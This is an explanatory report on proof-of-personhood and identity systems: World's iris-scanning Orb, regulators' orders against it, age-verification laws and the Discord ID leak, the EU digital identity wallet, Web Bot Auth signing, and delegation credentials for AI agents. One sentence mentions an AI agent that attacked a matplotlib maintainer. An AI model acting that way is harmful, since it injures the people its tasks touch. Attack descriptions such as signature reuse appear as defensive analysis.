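The Orb, an iris scanner about the size of a football, must check whether a living person is in front of it and whether that person has enrolled before. In *How Humans Take Back the Internet From AI Bots* (Bateman and Pickles, 2026), Nick Pickles, the company's policy chief, explains that it uses irises because fingerprints start to produce duplicates in very large databases and AI can now imitate faces and voices.

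1. The Orb photographs the person's eyes and face. Other sensors, including one for heat, help it tell a face from a picture on a tablet.
2. Software inside the Orb turns the pattern of each iris into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros.
3. The Orb sends the images and the code to the person's phone, which stores them in encrypted form. According to the company, it keeps no copy of the images.
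4. The code is also split into pieces, which go to computers run by separate outside organisations.
5. These computers jointly compare the new code with every earlier one. They learn whether it matches, but none of them sees a whole code.
6. If there is no match, the person receives a credential linked to their record in a public registry.

Splitting a code works roughly like this. To hide a 1, the phone picks two numbers at random, say 6 and 8, then chooses 7 as the third so that the total, 21, ends in 1. Each number goes to a different computer. No operator can tell from its own number whether the hidden digit is 0 or 1, however much computing power it has. The protection depends on the operators not pooling their numbers.

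Who runs the computers therefore matters a great deal. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the Korean university KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley among the operators, and reports that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation, the non-profit behind the network, is one. According to *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the company told the research firm Forrester that three organisations were taking part and that both the technology and their contracts barred them from sharing data. Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes* reports that World introduced split storage in 2024 and deleted its older iris codes. The security firm Least Authority examined the new method in its *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Final Audit Report*.

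Pickles describes personal data as flowing from the phone to the Orb and back to the phone. That fairly describes the photographs but leaves out the split codes. To recognise a returning person, any system must keep some data about everyone who has enrolled, and several regulators have objected to keeping such data.

### What a service receives

World redesigned the rest of the system in 2026 as World ID 4.0. Each person used to have a single secret key, but according to Coinlive, the registry now holds a record that can list several, so people can use more than one device, cancel a stolen key and appoint a recovery agent in case they lose all their keys. This solves much of the lost-phone problem in Adler and colleagues' design, though the recovery agent is another party an attacker could deceive.

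When someone opens an account at a dating site, the site sends their app a request with the site's identifier and the name of the action. The app uses these to create a "nullifier", which docs.rs' *world id primitives* defines as a one-time identifier derived from the user, the service and the action. The site receives the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof and can use it to refuse a second account, as it would with a pseudonym in Adler and colleagues' design.

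The app can't compute the nullifier without help from a group of computers that holds a second secret, also split into pieces. The app disguises its request first, much as a user disguises a token before a blind signature, so the computers don't learn the result. This partly answers Buterin's worry about coercion, because somebody who extracts a person's key would still need the network's help, which gives the network a chance to refuse.

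Services can also ask for a "session" proof to recognise a returning user. The session identifier does not guarantee that each user is a different person, so a petition that checked sessions instead of nullifiers could count the same person twice.

### Why uniqueness gets harder with scale

Two photographs of the same eye never give exactly the same code, because the lighting, eyelid position and angle change. The software therefore measures the share of bits that differ between two codes. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in about half of their bits, and codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. If the share is below a chosen threshold, the codes count as a match.

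Occasionally two strangers fall below the threshold. If this happens in a fraction *f* of comparisons and *N* people have already enrolled, the chance that a newcomer wrongly matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about *N* × *f* when that product is small.

With 20 million people enrolled and a false-match rate of one in a billion, a new applicant has about a 2% chance of being wrongly rejected. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of World's system. Enrolling the first 20 million people at that rate would produce about 200,000 false matches (*N*² × *f* ÷ 2, where *N* is the number of people enrolled and *f* is the false-match rate).

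*Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* argues that an operator can offset this growth by tightening the threshold, although its title seems to deny that the growth occurs. Lowering the threshold by one percentage point cuts the false-match rate almost tenfold. The first two columns below come from the paper's figures for the standard iris code, and the last two apply the formula to them.

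| Threshold (share of bits that differ) | False matches per comparison | Chance of a false match, 20 million enrolled | Chance of a false match, 8 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 4 million | 99% | virtually certain |
| 32% | 1 in 26 million | 54% | virtually certain |
| 31% | 1 in 185 million | 10% | virtually certain |
| 30% | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1.3% | 99.5% |
| 29% | 1 in 13 billion | 0.15% | 46% |

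If the trend holds, two more points would bring the last figure down to around 1%. There is good evidence that irises allow such low rates. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) compared every pair among 632,500 images from a border-control programme in the Middle East and found a false-match rate below one in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. Daugman invented the method he was testing, but the dataset was large and covered 152 nationalities.

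With a strict threshold, the system more often fails to recognise the same person. At a border this means taking a second photograph, but at an Orb it means issuing a second credential, so anyone who wants one has a reason to squint during the scan. World therefore needs a threshold strict enough to avoid turning away honest newcomers but lenient enough to catch people who come back. If it wrongly turns a newcomer away, it can't easily establish that they are somebody else, because it deliberately doesn't know who the earlier person was.

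### How many people use it

About 17 million people had enrolled by May 2026, according to Jon Bateman, who interviewed Pickles. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population. At the average pace since launch, around six million a year, World would need more than 160 years to reach a billion.

In April 2026, Tools for Humanity said in a Business Wire release that people had used World ID more than 450 million times. That is about 26 uses per enrolled person in almost three years. The total doesn't separate uses at independent services from those inside World's own app, where people have used the credential to collect free tokens. The same month, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

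Crowdfund Insider's *World Network Rolls Out Upgraded World ID Protocol and Expands Proof-of-Human Partnerships* covers integrations with the gaming companies Razer and Mythical Games and a tool for concert tickets, but Reddit was only exploring an integration. World now offers three levels of verification, not all of which require an Orb. A service that accepts a lower level may gain many more users, but it can't assume that they are all different people.

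Pickles gave a plausible reason for the slow uptake. Someone at a bank told him that companies know CAPTCHAs no longer stop advanced bots, but replacing them is expensive, so they absorb the losses for as long as they can. This supports the premise that replacements take years, but it also suggests that having a system ready early doesn't make services adopt it early.

### Banks, video calls and agents

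In October 2026, World launched its first industry-specific package, World ID for banking and finance. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) says it combines three existing products: the World ID app, a check for Zoom calls and AgentKit, a set of tools for AI agents. The Zoom check became generally available at the same time. The launch is not evidence that banks have bought the package.

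FinWave Japan also repeats a forecast that AI fraud could cost the United States $40 billion in 2027. That is nearly twice the losses the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2025, so the forecast can be right only if actual losses far exceed reported ones, losses grow very fast, or both.

The Zoom check is more useful against deepfakes than proof of personhood alone because it compares the face in the video with the one the Orb photographed at enrolment. The criminals who defrauded Arup were people and could have enrolled, but the faces they showed on the call were not theirs. Such a check should have caught the mismatch if Arup had required everyone on the call to pass it.

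AgentKit lets a person with a World ID vouch for an AI agent. A website can then verify that the agent is backed by a unique human without learning who that person is, and can apply one limit to all of that person's agents. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a way for businesses to check whether an agent represents an actual person.

In Pickles's example, a hair salon wants to know whether an agent was sent by a customer or is booking every free appointment on the East Coast. AgentKit suits that problem well. But he adds that a medical provider would need to know that the agent acts for the patient whose records it wants to see, and an anonymous credential can't show that. Proof that a human backs the agent also doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do.

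### Tokens, consent and the regulators

World gave people who enrolled some of its own cryptocurrency, often worth tens of dollars. Critics objected that someone who badly needs the money can't freely consent to handing over a biometric they can never change. The company replied that enrolment was voluntary, that it was not buying anyone's data, and that the tokens gave people a share in the network. Regulators and courts in several countries were not persuaded, though their reasons differed.

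| Place | What the authority did | Main grounds | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Government suspended enrolment in August 2023; the High Court ordered deletion of the data in May 2025 | No adequate impact assessment; tokens used to induce consent | The court allowed seven days for deletion, under the regulator's supervision |
| Spain | Temporary ban in March 2024 under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and no way to withdraw consent | A court refused to lift the ban; the company then agreed to stay away for the rest of the year or until Bavaria decided |
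| Hong Kong | Order to stop scanning in May 2024 | Excessive collection of face and iris images; storage for up to ten years | World had enrolled about 8,300 people there |
| South Korea | Fines of about 1.1 billion won ($830,000) in September 2024 | Inadequate notice and consent for sensitive data and its transfer abroad | World could continue if it made changes |
| Bavaria | Order in December 2024 to provide proper deletion, obtain explicit consent for some steps and erase some older data | Insufficient legal basis under the GDPR | The company appealed |
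| Brazil | Ban on paying for iris scans in January 2025 | Payment could prevent consent from being free | The regulator rejected an appeal and World paused enrolment |

The Bavarian decision matters most in Europe because Tools for Humanity has its European base there, which makes Bavaria's regulator the lead authority for the whole EU. The company's appeal depends on whether split iris codes are still personal data. It argues that they are anonymous because no operator can read them. The counter-argument is that the system as a whole still recognises a person who returns, which is why it keeps the codes.

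The right to deletion also conflicts with the rule of one credential per person. If World erases someone's iris code completely, that person can enrol again as a newcomer and return to every service that has banned them. To prevent this, World would have to keep some of the data it was asked to delete. A waiting period before deletion would slow abuse but wouldn't remove the conflict. Any issuer that recognises people by their bodies would have the same problem.

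None of these six orders was based on a leak of iris data. Most concerned how World had recruited people and what it had told them. A more careful company could have handled both better with the same technology. The objections to the amount of data collected and to deletion are more fundamental. The orders also redirected World more than they stopped it. Biometric Update reported the Korean fine together with the Orb's arrival in Guatemala, and two weeks later described a move away from Europe because of the GDPR. Authorities in Indonesia, the Philippines, Colombia and Thailand took action against World in 2025.

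World is winding down token-driven growth and plans to make money by charging companies for verification, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. Moving away from tokens weakens the consent objection for future users. It also removes the main reason many people had to visit an Orb, so the next few years will be a better test of whether people want the credential for its own sake.

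### Humanity Protocol and the value of a headcount

Humanity Protocol, a competitor, identifies people by their palms. Its first stage used an ordinary phone camera, so people could enrol at home instead of finding an Orb. But applicants control their own phones and may be able to feed them AI-generated images. The Orb's extra sensors and tamper protection are meant to prevent this.

The company's founder, Terence Kwok, reportedly said that about one million of the nine million IDs it had issued had been verified. On those figures, eight out of nine IDs were no better evidence of a unique person than ordinary accounts. World's 17 million is best compared with the one million verified IDs, and even that comparison is generous to the company, since a palm photographed at home is weaker evidence than an iris photographed by an Orb.

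Neither headcount measures how many people still control their own credentials. Pickles acknowledged that people had tried to share IDs and said World had added protections on the device and across the network, but he declined to describe them in detail. The secrecy is understandable, but it keeps outsiders from judging how well World prevents the kind of renting that overwhelmed Idena.

### One company's camera

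Altman runs OpenAI, whose products make it easier to imitate people, and co-founded a company that sells proof of being human. Critics say he profits from both the problem and the solution. The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't show that the solution fails, and the problem would exist without OpenAI because anyone can download capable models from other developers. The conflict is a better reason to distrust the company's forecasts than to dismiss its product. When Pickles calls bots an "existential threat to the future of the internet", he is describing a problem that his employer sells a product to solve. Investors and staff hold a large share of World's tokens, so they gain if people believe him.

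World tries to earn trust by opening its system to inspection. Worldcoin's *world-id-protocol* publishes the core code and security audits. The World Foundation runs some supporting services, but others can run their own. The Orb's design is also open, and Pickles said an earlier version had gone to the hacker conference DEF CON for scrutiny.

Openness helps less with the Orb than with the software. Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof, but a valid credential doesn't show that a trustworthy Orb photographed a real eye. If the network accepted Orbs built by anyone, a fraudster could build one that enrolled imaginary people. Somebody therefore has to decide which Orbs the network accepts, and publishing the code doesn't limit that power.

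Pickles says World expects to be one of a range of solutions, which would bring it closer to the plural identity Buterin favours. But in World's business, the most successful issuer tends to pull further ahead, because a credential becomes more valuable to services as more people hold it, and to people as more services accept it.

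## Age checks and the European identity wallet

World could only invite services to ask for its credential, and most have put off doing so. Age-check laws leave them less choice. In 2025, Britain and Australia began requiring many services to check their users' ages, when hardly anyone had a privacy-protecting credential to show. These laws are the closest thing to a real test of the fifth premise of the case for building early, that institutions under pressure will turn to invasive identification. The test is imperfect because the pressure came from concern about children rather than from AI agents.

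### What services chose

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that carry pornography or certain other harmful content to use "highly effective" age checks. The communications regulator, Ofcom, accepts several methods, including documents, face scans, credit cards and digital identity wallets. It does not accept users simply ticking a box to confirm their age. In late 2025 Ofcom fined the pornography provider AVS £1 million, its largest fine up to then, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*.

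Australia's law, which took effect on 10 December 2025, bars under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms. Computing's *Discord breach sparks privacy fears as proof-of-age IDs leak through third-party provider* (2025) reports that platforms must use several methods of checking age and let people appeal mistakes. The law also forbids platforms from making a government document the only option. Britain is preparing a similar ban, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026).

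The age check British children now encounter most often is facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a selfie. It doesn't need a name, but it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so services usually keep document uploads as a fallback. Some platforms prefer age inference, which estimates age from how someone uses their account. The chat platform Discord announced such a system in February 2026. It uses how long an account has existed, its activity and the device. Anyone it can't identify as an adult has to scan their face or upload a document to lift the restrictions for teenagers.

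Inference requires the least from users, but Ofcom has "serious doubts" about whether some versions work and warns that they may miss many children, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). If regulators reject inference, platforms will have to rely more on checking faces and documents.

The fifth premise is therefore about half right. Services turned to methods that many people find intrusive, but the most common one, age estimation, doesn't attach a legal name to what people do online. Services asked for identity documents mainly when the estimate failed.

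### What the checks achieved

At the end of January 2026, 77 of the 100 most popular pornography services in Britain checked ages, another 7 blocked British visitors, and the other 16 did neither, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). About 8% of children who use the internet tried to reach pornography, and Ofcom found that half of them only reached sites with age checks. About 87% of these children's visits lasted less than 30 seconds, as would be expected if a check had stopped them. Without a comparable figure from before the law, it is hard to say how much of this the checks caused.

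The results for social media are weaker. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that 51% of children aged 8 to 17 on popular services had been asked to prove their age, up from 41% before the duties began. Only 5% said they had got around a check, though 16% thought they could. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months. A VPN can make a British user appear to be abroad, where no check applies, but people also use VPNs for other reasons. The 5% figure is probably too low, because children may not admit to evasion.

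Australia's online safety regulator said in January 2026 that platforms had closed about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the platforms acted, but one child may have had several accounts, and the count doesn't measure how many children opened new ones.

### The Discord leak

The main drawback of document checks is that the documents can be stolen, which happened within three months of the British rules taking effect. On 20 September 2025, intruders got into a customer support system used for Discord and had access for 58 hours, according to Windows Central's *Hackers infiltrate Discord's ID checks, and it's bad news*. They took names, email addresses, messages to the support team, partial card numbers and photographs of passports and driving licences.

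Discord said that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their documents exposed. Cyber Daily reported that the malware researcher vx-underground put the number of stolen photographs at 2,185,151. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to extort money from Discord, and Discord had a reason to count narrowly.

The parties also disagree about the cause. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Discord blamed a breach at 5CA, its customer support contractor. 5CA denied that anyone had hacked its systems or that it handled identity documents for Discord, but said that human error might have contributed.

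SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that, according to Discord, its contractor used the photographs to review appeals about age. An adult whom the automatic check had taken for a child could appeal by sending in a document, which was then stored with ordinary support requests. The weak point was this fallback, which every method that estimates age needs, so a service can build up a large store of passports even if its main check doesn't require them.

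### A proof of age without the passport

The European Union's answer is to let people prove their age without handing over a document. Regulation 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer a European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that holds identity data, driving licences, diplomas and similar records. The European Commission has commissioned a smaller age-verification app, built on the same technical basis, that shows only whether its holder is above a certain age. Both work in roughly the same way. Suppose Marta, who is 34, wants to use an adult video site.

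1. Marta identifies herself to an issuer, for example by letting the app read the chip in her passport. The issuer confirms her date of birth.
2. Her phone creates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected hardware if it has any, and sends the issuer the public key.
3. The issuer signs a credential that contains facts about Marta and her phone's public key. The age app's credential contains little beyond "over 18: yes", while a wallet's identity credential also includes her name and date of birth.
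4. The phone stores the credential behind a PIN or fingerprint.
5. The video site asks for a single fact, whether she is over 18. The app shows her the request and she approves it.
6. The site checks the issuer's signature. It also sends a fresh random number for the phone to sign with its private key, which shows that nobody has copied the credential to another device.

The site doesn't have to contact the issuer during the visit, so the issuer doesn't learn where Marta has been.

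If a credential contains several facts, step 5 requires a technique called selective disclosure, because a signature covers an exact message and deleting Marta's name would make it invalid. The issuer adds a different long random number to each fact, puts each pair through a hash function, and signs the list of results. Marta sends the site the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and the random number that belongs to it. The site hashes the fact and the number together and finds the result on the list. The other entries look like gibberish, so the site can't read Marta's other facts from them.

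Without the random numbers, the site could find the user's date of birth by hashing all of the about 40,000 plausible dates in a fraction of a second and seeing which result matched.

### How a reused credential leaves a trail

Selective disclosure hides Marta's name, but sites can still trace her. The signature, the list of hashes and the phone's public key are the same every time she uses the credential, so any of them can serve as a serial number. If she shows the credential to the video site and later uses it to give a bank her name, the site and the bank can compare records and work out who watched the videos.

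One remedy is to issue credentials in batches. Marta receives 30 copies, the number that the age app's specification recommends. They have the same facts but different random numbers, phone keys and signatures. The app uses each copy once and throws it away, so two sites that compare records find nothing in common. But batches don't provide full unlinkability, because an issuer that kept a list of the copies could look up Marta's name if the video site sent it the copy she used.

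A zero-knowledge proof protects privacy better. Marta's phone proves that it holds a validly signed credential with "over 18: yes" on it, and that it controls the matching private key, without revealing the signature, the hashes or the public key. Each proof is new, and even the issuer can't connect it to her. Adler and colleagues rely on the same property for personhood credentials. But governments mostly use signature methods that weren't designed for such proofs. Google researchers published a practical way around this in 2024, but the age app's original specification made batches the standard method and left zero-knowledge proofs for later.

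| | Can two sites link Marta's visits? | Can a site and the issuer identify her? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential, reused | Yes | Yes | No protection against tracking |
| Batch of single-use copies | No | Yes | Someone who proves their age five times a day needs a new batch every six days |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | More computation, and sharing is harder to detect |

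The table covers only the credential. Sites may still recognise Marta by her network address or browser settings.

An adult could share their proof of age by setting up a phone to answer age checks for other people's children. If the proofs are perfectly unlinkable, a site can't tell that 10,000 visitors are relying on the same adult. With batches, the issuer would at least notice someone who asked for hundreds of them. The fixed pseudonyms of personhood credentials would limit sharing but, as Porcelli found, the European wallets can't yet support them. An anonymous proof of age therefore shows that some adult is involved, but it wouldn't help a petition count its signatories.

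The best-known security flaw in the age app was much simpler. In April 2026, the security consultant Paul Moore showed that the published Android version didn't tie the PIN to the stored proof of age. Anyone who could edit the app's settings file could delete the old PIN, choose a new one and use the owner's proof. The same file held the counter that limited wrong guesses. The Commission described the code as a demonstration version. An attacker needs the phone and access to files that Android normally protects, and the stored proof reveals little, so the flaw threatened the reliability of the age check more than the owner's privacy. But a teenager who can unlock a parent's app can pass a site's age check, however good the cryptography is.

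### Three wallets by September

Member states were supposed to offer wallets by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 had done so in mid-September. By early December, the Latvian official Gatis Ozols expected practically no country to meet the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Both accounts can be true if the three early wallets don't yet have the certification the law requires.

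The delay was predictable. Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?* had reported a year earlier that the Netherlands was unlikely to be ready and that Bulgaria hadn't begun work on a state wallet. Euractiv later reported that the Commission and national experts still disagreed on important technical details. Yet a Council of the EU assessment of 42 digital policy recommendations found "significant progress" only on the wallet, partly because every member state was developing one, which is still far short of giving people a certified app.

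Some of the lost time went into protecting users. When a vote on the first five sets of technical rules failed in 2024, the digital rights group epicenter.works welcomed the delay in *Finally a no to overreaching ID systems* as a chance to improve the text, and argued that diligence mattered more than speed. The time needed for these protections is a problem for anyone who wants such systems early. The Commission proposed the wallet in 2021, so a 2027 launch would mean six years of work, and critics still consider the safeguards unfinished.

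The European plan deals with the reluctance that has slowed World ID. A year after the wallet deadline, banks, insurers, telecoms providers, energy suppliers and large online platforms will have to accept wallets, according to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. Adler and colleagues wanted governments to make this kind of decision. People will still be free not to have a wallet. But platforms that have to accept wallets can still offer face scans, so the rule adds a private option without removing the intrusive ones.

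### How identity systems spread

Opponents of age checks would object even if the software worked perfectly. In *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation calls age-verification mandates "a censorship and surveillance nightmare". A person who has to prove something before reading can no longer read without permission, whatever the proof reveals. A convenient credential could make this worse. Sites that ask for a passport today lose visitors, which discourages them from asking, but far more sites may demand proof if it takes only one tap.

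The American Social Security number shows how such demands accumulate. The government created it to keep records for a pension scheme, but in 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it in any new system that needed to identify people. The tax authority later adopted it, and from 1970 banks had to collect it. Private companies then used the number because everybody already had one. DiResta points out that each step may have seemed reasonable at the time.

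India's Aadhaar spread faster. It began as a unique identity number and became a biometric system that people need for benefits, banking and insurance. When fingerprint checks failed, some people entitled to food rations reportedly went without them. In 2018, India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare and taxes but struck down the rules that made people link it to bank accounts and mobile phones. Courts can reverse some of the spread, but more than a billion people had enrolled by the time of the ruling.

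In these examples, more records became linked through one number, and more parts of life required that number. Unlinkable credentials would prevent most of the linking, but they would not stop more places from asking for proof. They might even encourage it, because officials could truthfully say that each check reveals almost nothing.

The European wallet's purpose has grown before most people can get one. It was originally meant to cut paperwork, for instance when opening a bank account in another country. Euractiv reports that it would now be central to any EU plan to restrict social media by age. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) describes warnings from digital rights groups that a system meant to protect privacy could make Europeans easier to track.

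Voluntary enrolment is a weak protection against this. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) draws on a comparison of seven national identity systems, including India's and Estonia's, and concludes that people often enrol because life is difficult without the credential.

The Discord leak is the best argument for building a private credential. Where the law already requires an age check, the alternative is often a photograph of a passport kept in a company's support system. Refusing to build the credential would leave that law in place, though it would remove one excuse for passing the next one. A critic's view of the wallet therefore depends largely on whether they think more such laws will pass even without it.

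### Safeguards in Estonia and Utah

DiResta offers two examples of identity systems that limit official power. Estonia's electronic identity system has mandatory logs that let any citizen see who has looked at their data and when. This deters curious officials and police officers more than a rule that nobody can check, because they know the person concerned can find out. The logs work because the data sits in databases that record every access. They are less useful once someone has sent a copy of a passport to a private company. A log of every age check would itself be sensitive. The European wallet is supposed to keep its log for the user, who can see which services requested which data.

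Utah recently enacted a framework for State-Endorsed Digital Identity, which requires the holder's consent and gives them control over each disclosure. The American Civil Liberties Union, normally a critic of digital identity, has praised it, but the framework is too new to have a track record. Consent also means little if every landlord, employer and website asks for the same proof and turns away people who refuse. To prevent that, a law would have to restrict who may ask for proof.

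Both sets of safeguards depend on legislatures leaving them in place. The printed warning on the Social Security card didn't bind later governments.

### What people say they would use

In a November 2025 survey by DiResta and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of American respondents said they would use digital credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would use them for social media. DiResta gave these figures ahead of the survey's publication. They agree with Ide and Sharma's much smaller set of interviews.

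People therefore seem most willing to use credentials where they are least needed, since banks already know who their customers are.

Other polling seems to point the opposite way. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites a survey in which about 71% of Americans supported age verification for social media accounts. That is a different question, since people can favour a rule that protects children and still not want to show a credential themselves. The same review warns that answers about unfamiliar technology may not predict what people will do, partly because respondents know little about it and partly because they give the answer that sounds responsible. People who are already locked out of a platform and must choose between a wallet and a face scan may also answer differently from those who can still refuse both.

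## Web Bot Auth and delegation: agents that identify themselves

Personhood credentials and age checks require people to prove something about themselves. AI agents could instead prove what they are, which in principle leaves human visitors alone. This depends on operators, the companies or people who run the agents, wanting sites to recognise their agents. Many do, including those behind search crawlers and shopping assistants. Some now use Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing a program's requests to websites. A signature shows where a request comes from, but not whom the agent is acting for or what it may do, so other groups are working on delegation.

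### Why names and addresses are weak evidence

Every program that requests a web page sends a line of text naming itself, called the user agent string. The sender can write anything there, so a scraper can call itself Googlebot. According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the specification for Web Bot Auth, many honest agents run on Chromium, the free software that Google's browser is built on, and identify themselves as Chromium so that pages display properly.

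Sites can also compare the visitor's network address with a list that the operator publishes. But many agents run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and may later pass to another customer. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and a used block may come with a bad reputation. Setting up a separate password with each site would work for a few partners but not for the whole web.

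### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a digital signature.

1. The operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent chooses which parts to sign. It has to include the name of the site it is visiting and the address that leads to the key file. It can add other parts, such as the exact page.
3. The agent adds the current time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key, then signs everything with the private key.
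4. The site fetches the key file from the address in the request and keeps a copy for later visits.
5. The site checks the signature and the expiry time.
6. The site applies its own policy to that address. It can let the agent in, limit how many requests it makes or block it.

A simplified request for a shop's tent page might contain the following.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and page | Fetch /tents |
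| Site | shop.example |
| Operator's address | agents.example |
| Parts signed | Action, page, site, operator's address |
| Signed at | 10:00:00 |
| Expires at | 10:01:00 |
| Key fingerprint | 7fK2… |
| Signature | mX9c… |

If an agent signs the page address, changing "/tents" to "/checkout" invalidates the signature. But the specification doesn't require agents to sign the address. If an agent signs only the required parts, anyone who obtains the request can reuse the signature for any page on the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the quantity and delivery address in an order form, unless the agent adds a hash of the body.

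A site could still attribute a visit to the wrong operator if it looked up only the key. An impostor could publish a key at its own address and, once the site had stored it, sign a request with that key but give Google's address. The site would find the key, accept the signature and record a visit from Google. The specification therefore requires sites to look up the key and the address together. The specification has no quick remedy for a stolen key. The operator can delete the public key from its file, but a site that keeps copies for a day may accept the thief's requests until its copy expires.

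### In use before it is finished

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and, according to Rijo, was using it to verify bots by July. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has moved more slowly. Under its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter, the working group was supposed to send its main specifications for approval by April 2026, but it did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September. Several participants at a November 2025 meeting objected and wanted to define the use cases first, according to the IETF's minutes. Two Cloudflare engineers had doubts about the method's security. One of them, Patton (2025), asked other specialists about tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it.

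Several large companies support Web Bot Auth, but some sign only part of their agents' traffic. Akamai, which like Cloudflare delivers and protects other companies' websites, checks signatures on its own servers and lets customers decide whether to allow, delay or block the agent. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some of its agents' requests are signed and advises sites to keep checking network addresses too. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing research by the security company DataDome, that Meta began signing some requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. Rijo also lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, among the signers.

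The premise that replacements take years and need many parties looks about half right here. Cloudflare had a working version within two months because it sits in front of millions of websites and could check signatures for all of them. But a year and a half after the proposal, a site still can't reject a request that claims to be from Google just because it is unsigned, since many genuine Google requests are unsigned too.

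### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature ties the request to the stated address. If the address belongs to a well-known company, the site can infer who runs the agent. Otherwise, the site can tell only whether the same party has visited before. The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer could have registered an address, signed every request and remained anonymous.

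The site doesn't learn who the principal is even when the operator is well known, because the charter excludes authenticating the end user. Amazon's service currently signs its customers' traffic with its own key, so a site can't use the signature to block only the customer whose agent causes trouble. Amazon plans to give customers separate keys. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general problem as intermediaries that hide users from servers.

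*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one response, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. The ID protects users' privacy only if it differs from site to site, as the pseudonyms in the 2024 proposal do. Neither the ID nor World's AgentKit shows what the user has allowed the agent to do.

### From shared passwords to delegation

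Chan and colleagues want agents to carry an "agent ID" that holds information about one running copy of an agent. Besides a link to the principal, the ID could include certificates showing which tools the agent can use, what data it collects and how independently it may act.

Current practice is much cruder. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys. Others let agents use an employee's login. Such an agent can do anything the employee can, and the records don't show whether the agent or the employee acted.

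In a 2025 report, the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains a common standard for logging in, proposed addressing this problem with "on behalf of" credentials, which identify both the person and the agent. When an agent needs human approval, a request is sent to the person's own device. Otsuka and colleagues object that this method can't keep up with autonomous agents. People who receive dozens of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them.

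Another problem arises when an agent hands part of its job to another agent. Each step should narrow the permission, so that no agent down the chain can do more than the person originally allowed. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving one program access to an account on another, handles a single step well but not a chain of them. No standard they reviewed covers the whole process from granting a permission to accounting for its use.

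### An agent with $200 to spend

For example, Ines could use a delegation credential to let her agent buy camping equipment at one shop today for no more than $200 in total.

1. Her phone displays these terms, and she approves them with a fingerprint.
2. The phone signs a permission containing the shop's name, the limit, an expiry time of midnight, a serial number and the agent's public key.
3. The agent sends the shop an order, signs it with its own private key and attaches the permission.
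4. The shop checks the operator's signature, then Ines's signature on the permission, and confirms that the agent holds the key that the permission names.
5. It checks the shop's name, the time and the amount left, and looks up the serial number on a list of cancelled permissions.
6. If everything is in order, the shop accepts the order, deducts the amount and sends Ines a receipt.

| Time | What happens | Amount left | Result |
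|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent orders a $140 tent | $60 | Accepted |
| 11:00 | Agent orders a $75 sleeping bag | $60 | Refused, over the limit |
| 15:00 | Ines cancels the permission | – | Serial number goes on the list |
| 15:10 | Agent orders $20 of tent pegs | $60 | Refused if the shop checks the current list |
| 00:01 | Agent tries again | – | Refused, expired |

The shop has to keep a running total, because if it only compared each order with $200, the agent could spend $200 repeatedly. Cancellation also depends on how often the shop updates its list. A shop that downloads it once an hour might still accept the order for tent pegs at 15:10, but Ines could lose at most the remaining $60. The expiry time still applies even if the shop never sees the cancellation.

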